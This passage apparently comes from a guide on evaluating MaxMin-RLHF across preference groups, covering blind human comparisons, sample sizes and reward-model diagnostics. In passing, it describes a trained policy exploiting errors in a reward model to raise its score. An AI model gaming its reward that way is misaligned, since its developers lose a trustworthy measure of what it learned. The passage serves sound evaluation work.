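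Members of each group should then compare the trained policy's responses with the starting model's, without knowing which is which. Reward models from the pool can't replace these raters, because the policy has trained on those models' errors. The MaxMin-RLHF win rates came from 50 prompts, which is too few. Using 1,000 would reduce the standard error to about 1.6 percentage points.

If the group has its own reward model, comparing that model's scores before and after training helps explain a low win rate for the group. If the group's reward rose, the policy has probably exploited errors in the reward model, which calls for a better reward model. If the group's reward fell while the combined reward rose, the weights favour responses that the group doesn't want, and new weights could correct this. If the combined reward favours the group's responses but neither reward moved much, the policy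 may rarely write such responses. The developer can check this by sampling from the starting model and, if such responses are rare, will need a better starting point.
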